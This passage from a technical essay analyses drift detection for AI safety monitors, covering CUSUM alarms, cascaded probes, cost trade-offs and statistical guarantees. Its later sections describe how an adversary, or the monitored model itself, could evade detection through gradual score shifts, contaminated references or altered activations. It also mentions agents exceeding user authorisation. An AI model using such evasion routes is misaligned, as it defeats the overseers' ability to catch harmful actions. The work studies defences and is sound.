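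A cascade helps when the probe is uncertain, but drift can make a probe confidently wrong. If dilution keeps the score of a long attack far below the lower threshold, the prompt never reaches Flash. A drift alarm could send such an episode to Flash regardless of its score. Running Flash on these episodes may cost more than one would expect from the number of alarms, because long episodes have more chances to set off a false alarm and more text to read.

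Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another two-stage check, this one for a coding agent. A language model first quickly flags or passes each action that needs checking, then reasons at length about the ones it flagged. The second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of actions. Because the system blocks an action only if both stages flag it, the second stage also increased misses, from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised.

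At a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, the chance of at least one false block in 200 checked actions is 55% if errors are independent. This is tolerable because the agent usually needs only one retry to find another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks a person.

The limit of 20 blocks also works as a crude drift alarm. At the normal rate of about 0.4%, 2,000 checked actions would produce about eight false blocks. If drift raised the rate to 5%, the total would reach 20 after about 400 actions. Reaching the limit gives a person a chance to review the episode, but they can't tell from the count alone whether the classifier is misfiring or the agent is misbehaving.

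In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested selective escalation on agents that operate a desktop computer. Their CUSUM tracks signs that a task is failing, such as repeated screens and phrases like "not working". They let the agent retry 70 tasks it had failed and brought in a stronger model only after an alarm. The alarm sounded on 38 tasks, and the agent succeeded on 23 of the 70. Using the stronger model to plan all 70 tasks from the start also produced 23 successes. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the alarm, because the two arms used the stronger model differently. The alarm also detects failing tasks rather than failing monitors.

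#### When the second monitor weakens too

Text monitors can also get worse as a transcript grows, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and two of the seven models in *The Oversight Gap* did. *Paranoid Monitors* reports that, on artificially lengthened transcripts of a bank-transfer task, standard monitors rated harmless runs as more suspicious than malicious ones once the context exceeded 30,000 tokens. If a false drift alarm sends a long harmless episode to such a monitor, the monitor could wrongly flag the episode as malicious.

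The proposed remedy is to have the monitor extract a ledger of facts and then judge the ledger. At more than 50,000 tokens, this raised the average gap in suspicion scores between malicious and harmless runs from about zero to more than 1.5.

Anthropic's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, leaving out the agent's own text and the results of its tools. This keeps the input short, and in a later test the classifier's detection rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer.

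Telling the second monitor what to look for may also help. *The Oversight Gap* tested whether nine text monitors could spot replies that contained the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. Telling them to check whether the value suited the field raised their average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%. A drift alarm can't identify the harm, but the second monitor could start reading at the point where a CUSUM estimates the change began.

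#### Restart the context

A developer could start a fresh context with a short summary of the work so far, which would return the episode to a length at which the monitor works. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that managing the context can reduce the decline in models' performance on long searches. The effect on a safety probe is unknown. In the coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied, the model's manner had shifted, and replacing earlier history with a summary hardly changed it.

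Restarting after a false alarm can also waste more than a correct alarm saves. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated when it is worth stopping a simulated robot after an alarm and restarting its task. They counted a reset as one unit of cost and a typical successful run as a tenth of a unit. One detector caught 88% of failures, but so late that each correct alarm saved only about 0.09 units. Each false alarm added about 1.24 units, because the robot had to be reset and repeat a task it would have completed.

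With failures in 13.7% of runs, the alarm would break even at a false-alarm rate of 1.01%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even at only 2.0% to 3.3%. The prices are assumptions, but the alarm still lost money when the researchers assumed running time was five times as expensive.

When Kumar and colleagues stopped runs at the alarm without restarting them, they saved 28% of the agent's output tokens, but the share of tasks the agent fully solved fell from 80.3% to 72.3%.

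#### Pause for a person

People become less careful when they review many requests, even though a careful expert might be the best judge of an unusual episode. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a coding agent asked each of 1,053 paid testers to approve a series of ordinary commands and one clearly dangerous one. The testers caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

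Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers weren't protecting their own code. A drift alarm would also interrupt people much less often than an approval request for every command. But if more than 99% of the alarms are false, as in the invented service, reviewers could soon learn to dismiss them. Human review is better suited to the few episodes left after a check that takes less effort.

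### A drift alarm or a fixed length

A developer could avoid drift detection altogether by switching on the second monitor in every episode that passes a fixed length. To compare the two rules, let $c$ be the cost of having the second monitor read one action, including the cost of its own false alarms, and let $K$ be the average number of actions it reads per episode. Let $q$ be the chance that an episode contains a harmful action that the first monitor misses because it has failed, and $H$ the cost of letting that action through. The second monitor is running for a share $G$ of these actions, and when it is running it misses a share $r$ of them. The expected cost per episode is

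$$cK + qH\left[1-G(1-r)\right],$$

so the drift alarm is the cheaper rule when

$$c\,(K_{\text{length}}-K_{\text{drift}}) \;>\; q\,H\,(1-r)\,(G_{\text{length}}-G_{\text{drift}}).$$

The left side is the money saved on the second monitor. The right side is the cost of the additional harm that gets through.

In another invented example, every episode has 2,000 actions. The drift detector raises a false alarm in 1% of episodes, on average halfway through, so the second monitor reads an average of about ten actions per episode. With the detector, the second monitor is running for 60% of the harmful actions that the first monitor misses. Under the length rule, it always starts at action 1,000, reads 1,000 actions per episode and is running for 85% of the harmful actions that the first monitor misses. The second monitor misses 20% of the harmful actions it reads, $q$ is one in 10,000, and reading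 an action costs a tenth of a cent.

The drift alarm is then cheaper if letting a harmful action through costs less than about $50,000. Above that, the length rule is worth its higher price. If the second monitor misses 55% of harm on long transcripts, as Flash Lite did, the break-even point rises to about $88,000 because the extra coverage catches less harm.

When both rules use the same amount of computing, only $G$ matters. If all episodes have 2,000 actions, a length rule that reads ten actions per episode can't start until action 1,990, and almost any drift detector would do better. If instead one episode in a hundred is far longer than the rest, and the monitor fails mainly in those, a length rule can cover nearly all the failures with about the same amount of computing, so the drift detector would add little.

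The closest experiments conflict on whether an alarm works better than stopping after a fixed number of steps. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that stopping the robot at step 168 cost 0.004 units more per completed task than never intervening, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The alarm cost 0.084 units more. When Kumar and colleagues allowed false alarms on 10% of successful runs, their CUSUM caught 41% of failures, compared with 34% for a fixed number of steps. But its false-alarm rate tripled when they applied the same threshold to runs planned by a stronger model. Both experiments studied task failure, and in both the failed runs tended to be longer, which favours a rule based on length.

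## What the guarantees are worth against someone trying to avoid detection

These cost comparisons assume that monitor failures are accidents that happen at a fixed rate. A user trying to evade the monitor can influence when and how its scores change, and most of the proofs behind the guarantees don't cover that case.

The limits on false alarms hold up best against someone trying to avoid detection, but they don't guarantee that the detector will catch anyone. Ville's inequality and whole-episode calibration both limit alarms in episodes where nothing is wrong. A detector that never alarms satisfies both limits, so one with a 1% chance of raising any false alarm during an episode can still miss every failure.

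The CUSUM's guarantee of optimal detection delay assumes that the size of the change doesn't depend on the detector's settings. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyzes an adversary who chooses the size knowing $\gamma$, the required average run length before a false alarm. At a shift of about $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$ standard deviations, the delay grows in proportion to $\gamma$ instead of $\log\gamma$, so a true alarm takes about as long to arrive as a false one.

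With the earlier run length of 190,000 steps, that shift is only 0.002 standard deviations, which would hardly affect a monitor's error rates. The paper's result on total damage matters more. If the damage per step is proportional to the shift, the maximum damage an adversary can do before the alarm sounds grows as $\sqrt{\gamma}$, so making false alarms 100 times rarer allows about ten times as much damage.

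Conf-Guard's guarantee limits missed attacks only when the attackers are exchangeable with those in its calibration set. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiring randomly selected red teams to attack the system and using their attacks as calibration data. The guarantee then covers attackers like those teams, but not attackers who change their methods after seeing what the deployed system stops.

If the distribution of attacks changes from $P$ to $Q$, a miss rate that was at most $\alpha$ satisfies only

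$$\text{miss rate under } Q \;\le\; \alpha+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

where TV is the total variation distance. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, give this bound for thresholds on agents' tool calls. At a distance of 0.5, a 10% limit on misses becomes 60%, and nobody can measure the distance to attacks that haven't happened yet.

Guarantees from a test also stop applying when the testing stops. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers a system that earns an irrevocable certificate and then runs $H$ tasks unwatched. Suppose a normal system earns the certificate with probability at least $1-\beta$ and then causes a violation in a fraction $p$ of tasks. If an adversary can raise that fraction to $v$ afterwards, the expected number of extra violations can be at least

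$$H\,(v-p)\,(1-\beta).$$

With 200 tasks, a violation rate that rises from 1% to 5%, and a 95% chance of certification, the expected number of extra violations is 7.6. The result holds for every test, including those that make secret random choices, so watching the start of an episode closely doesn't justify trusting the rest.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited 6,000 conversations in *Breaking the Assumptions* and found that a CUSUM monitor for harmful conversations flagged about 12% of successful attacks and about 15% of the other conversations.

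### What a finite episode can reveal

Every drift detector with a false-alarm limit will miss some changes. To see how large they can be, give the detector more help than it would ever have. Suppose the scores are independent and standard normal, and the detector knows in advance when a possible fall would start and how large it would be. If $n$ steps remain after that point and the any-alarm risk is $\alpha$, the chance of detecting a fall of $\delta$ standard deviations is at most

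$$\Phi\!\left(\delta\sqrt{n}-z_\alpha\right).$$

$\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. For a 1% risk, $z_\alpha$ is 2.33. The table uses the monitor from the first section, which misses 9% of harmful actions before any drift. We assume that safe and harmful scores fall by the same amount.

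| Steps left after the change | Fall that the best detector catches half the time | Monitor's miss rate after that fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.04 | 38% |
| 20 | 0.52 | 20% |
| 200 | 0.16 | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 10% |

A small fall can go undetected for a long time but does little damage per step, and a large one can go undetected if it comes late. Accepting a 10% any-alarm risk would lower the first figure from 1.04 to 0.57. Correlation between neighbouring scores makes detection harder, and at a correlation of 0.9 the figure for 200 steps rises from 0.16 to about 0.59. If only harmful scores fall, the change can't be detected from harmless steps.

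A real detector has to watch for a change at any step. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, derive a lower bound on the delay that any detector can guarantee. For a normal shift of $\delta$ in an episode of $T$ steps, it is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\delta^2}\left[\ln T+\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln(1-\alpha-\beta)\right],$$

where $\beta$ is now the accepted chance of taking longer. With 2,000 steps, a 1% false-alarm risk and $\beta=0.1$, this gives 12 steps for a shift of one standard deviation and about 1,200 for a tenth of one. For a twentieth, it gives about 4,800 steps, which is longer than the episode. These figures are approximate because the bound becomes exact only for very long episodes.

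The user may also control the episode's length, and the false-alarm risk of a constant-threshold CUSUM grows with length. Huang and Veeravalli therefore raise the threshold with the logarithm of the step number, which keeps the total risk below $\alpha$ at any length when the scores are independent and the distributions are known. At a 1% risk, one version of their threshold is 12.0 at step 100 and 15.3 at step 2,000, compared with the constant 10.3 in the earlier worked example. The higher threshold delays detection of a late one-standard-deviation shift by about ten steps.

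If the detector has to learn the normal level from the episode itself, the guarantee also requires a stretch of normal behaviour first, about 540 steps for a one-standard-deviation shift in 2,000 steps. The guarantee doesn't cover a user who changes the scores sooner.

### References that absorb the change

*No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper* (2019) distinguishes a fixed reference group, which stops collecting observations after an initial period, from a landmark window, which keeps adding them. Suppose scores fall by 0.001 standard deviations per step for 2,000 steps. They end 2 standard deviations below a fixed reference collected before the episode, but only 1 below the average of a landmark window that began at step 1. A sliding reference hides almost all of the change, as in the earlier example. If the scores of harmful actions have fallen by the same amount, the monitor now misses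 74% of those actions.

Adding only scores that raised no alarm keeps large jumps out of the reference, but a series of small changes can still get in. Betting tests have the same contamination problem even when nobody is trying to cause it.

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), which is unrelated to Conf-Guard, limits this problem for AI agents that schedule industrial maintenance. Its monitor compares each prediction of a machine's remaining life with a reference based on recent accepted predictions, adjusted for elapsed time. A machine's remaining life can't rise, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle, so the reference can't follow just any slow trend. On healthy machines, this reduced the paper's measure of what an undetected attacker could achieve from 0.529 to 0.046.

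The drawback is that the reference can become outdated. If the true prediction moves and the monitor rejects it, the monitor compares the next predictions with the same old reference and may reject them too. Arunkumar and colleagues allowed for this by calibrating on complete machine histories, and the monitor escalated 2.7% of normal readings, within its 5% target. But no physical law restricts how a safety probe's scores can change, so a developer would have to choose a limit from data.

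### Defensive choices and their costs

A frozen reference taken from other episodes is the simplest protection against gradual change, because the user cannot alter it. However, Leong's tests showed that it causes more false alarms on varied harmless traffic.

A **limit on total movement** compares recent scores with a fixed starting level and raises an alarm when they have moved too far, however slowly. If the detector averages the last 100 scores in a 2,000-step episode and the scores are independent, keeping false alarms to 1% requires a limit of about 0.4 standard deviations. A fall of that size raises the example monitor's miss rate from 9% to 17%. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.9, the limit has to be about 1.6 standard deviations, and a fall of that size raises the miss rate to about 60%. The maintenance monitor uses a similar idea and has been tested, but there appears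 to be no test on an activation probe.

**Checks at random times** make it harder to behave well only during checks. Software could use the snapshot method at random steps to test the monitor on known harmful requests. If each step has a 2% chance of being checked, there is a 36% chance that no check falls within a 50-step failure, and a 5% chance for a 150-step failure. The betting test described earlier, when run on these requests, keeps its false-alarm limit whatever the user does. The checks require extra computation. With 20 requests per check, a 2,000-step episode would need about 800 requests.

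Random checks on activation probes appear to be untested, but Singh tested continuous monitoring of AI agents with permanent revocation. Even when the adversary could see the monitor's rule and current statistic, monitoring reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned task opportunities. Revocation also reduced the number of tasks the agents ran, which may explain some of the drop in violations. The monitor also had information on which tasks had ended in a violation, which a drift detector usually lacks.

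A second signal helps most when it fails on different cases from the first. If one monitor misses 9% of harmful actions and another misses 20%, together they miss 1.8% if their errors are independent and 9% if the second misses every action the first misses. Both figures are averages over test cases, and a hostile user can look for cases that both monitors miss.

Leong tested this approach with text classifiers and larger language models. GPT-4o-mini flagged 41 of 49 adversarial prompts and 7 of 1,000 benign ones. Leong recommends such comparisons as tripwires for attackers who don't adapt to them.

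The second monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. When Leong limited o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16 tokens, including hidden reasoning, none returned a valid score for any of 100 prompts. Software that assigns a default score to an empty reply would treat this failure as a normal result. Counting empty replies as monitor failures is safer but creates more cases to review.

**Recalibration on fresh red-team episodes** updates the threshold as attacks change. Rahman and colleagues tested it on fields in tool calls, such as an email's recipient, with the limit that untrusted text could improperly set a field no more than 2% of the time. As they gradually made the detector noisier, the violation rate rose from 1.7% to 5.7% with a frozen threshold but stayed between 0.1% and 0.5% with recalibration. The recalibrated system also had separate thresholds for different kinds of field,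 so recalibration alone may not explain the difference.

Recalibration needs newly labelled cases and can't make a weak score informative. In one test on a new kind of attack, it kept violations within the limit only by blocking or changing 84% of harmless fields.

Repeated recalibration has another problem if attackers respond to every new threshold. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study conformal prediction when deploying a predictor changes the data. They measure the strength of this reaction by $L$, the most that the data distribution can move, in total variation, per unit of change in the predictor. For $L<1$, the number of calibration cases needed grows by a factor of about

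$$\frac{1}{(1-L)^2},$$

which is 4 at $L=0.5$ and 100 at $L=0.9$. At $L\ge1$, no method can guarantee the promised coverage in every such setting while still giving informative predictions. Their experiments include partly simulated credit scoring, not attacks on monitors, and the value of $L$ for people trying to evade a safety probe is unknown.

A **cap on episode length** keeps the monitor within the range of lengths on which the developer calibrated it and limits how long a small change can continue unnoticed. In the earlier calculation, the largest fall that escapes detection half the time, measured as its size multiplied by the number of steps it lasts, is 33 for a 200-step episode and 104 for a 2,000-step one. But ten 200-step episodes allow a total of 330, about three times as much as one 2,000-step episode, unless the detector carries evidence from one episode to the next. Users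 also lose progress at each restart, and the benefit of a cap for activation probes is untested.

### When the model is the adversary

A hostile user can influence activations only through what the model reads. A model that altered its own activations could, in principle, keep the scores for harmful actions within the normal range, because the same computation would produce both the actions and the numbers that the monitor checks. Neither a frozen reference nor a limit on total movement would then detect those actions.

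Some of the other defences would weaken too. Random timing helps little if the model recognises test questions by their content and represents them differently from real work. A text-reading monitor doesn't depend on the activations, but the model writes much of the text it reads. Calibration on earlier episodes is informative only if the model represented harm the same way then.

There is less evidence on whether a model would alter its own activations to avoid a probe, or how well it could. Zhang and colleagues studied attacks by users, and the adversaries in Singh's study were outside controllers, so neither study answers these questions. Recent models can leave specified content out of their written reasoning, but controlling text is different from controlling internal states, so this ability doesn't settle the matter.

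Arunkumar and colleagues keep the calibration data, thresholds and monitoring code outside the agent's software environment, where neither the agent nor someone who has taken control of it can edit them. A coding agent with access to files needs the same separation. Separation protects the detector's settings but not the activations, which still come from the model.
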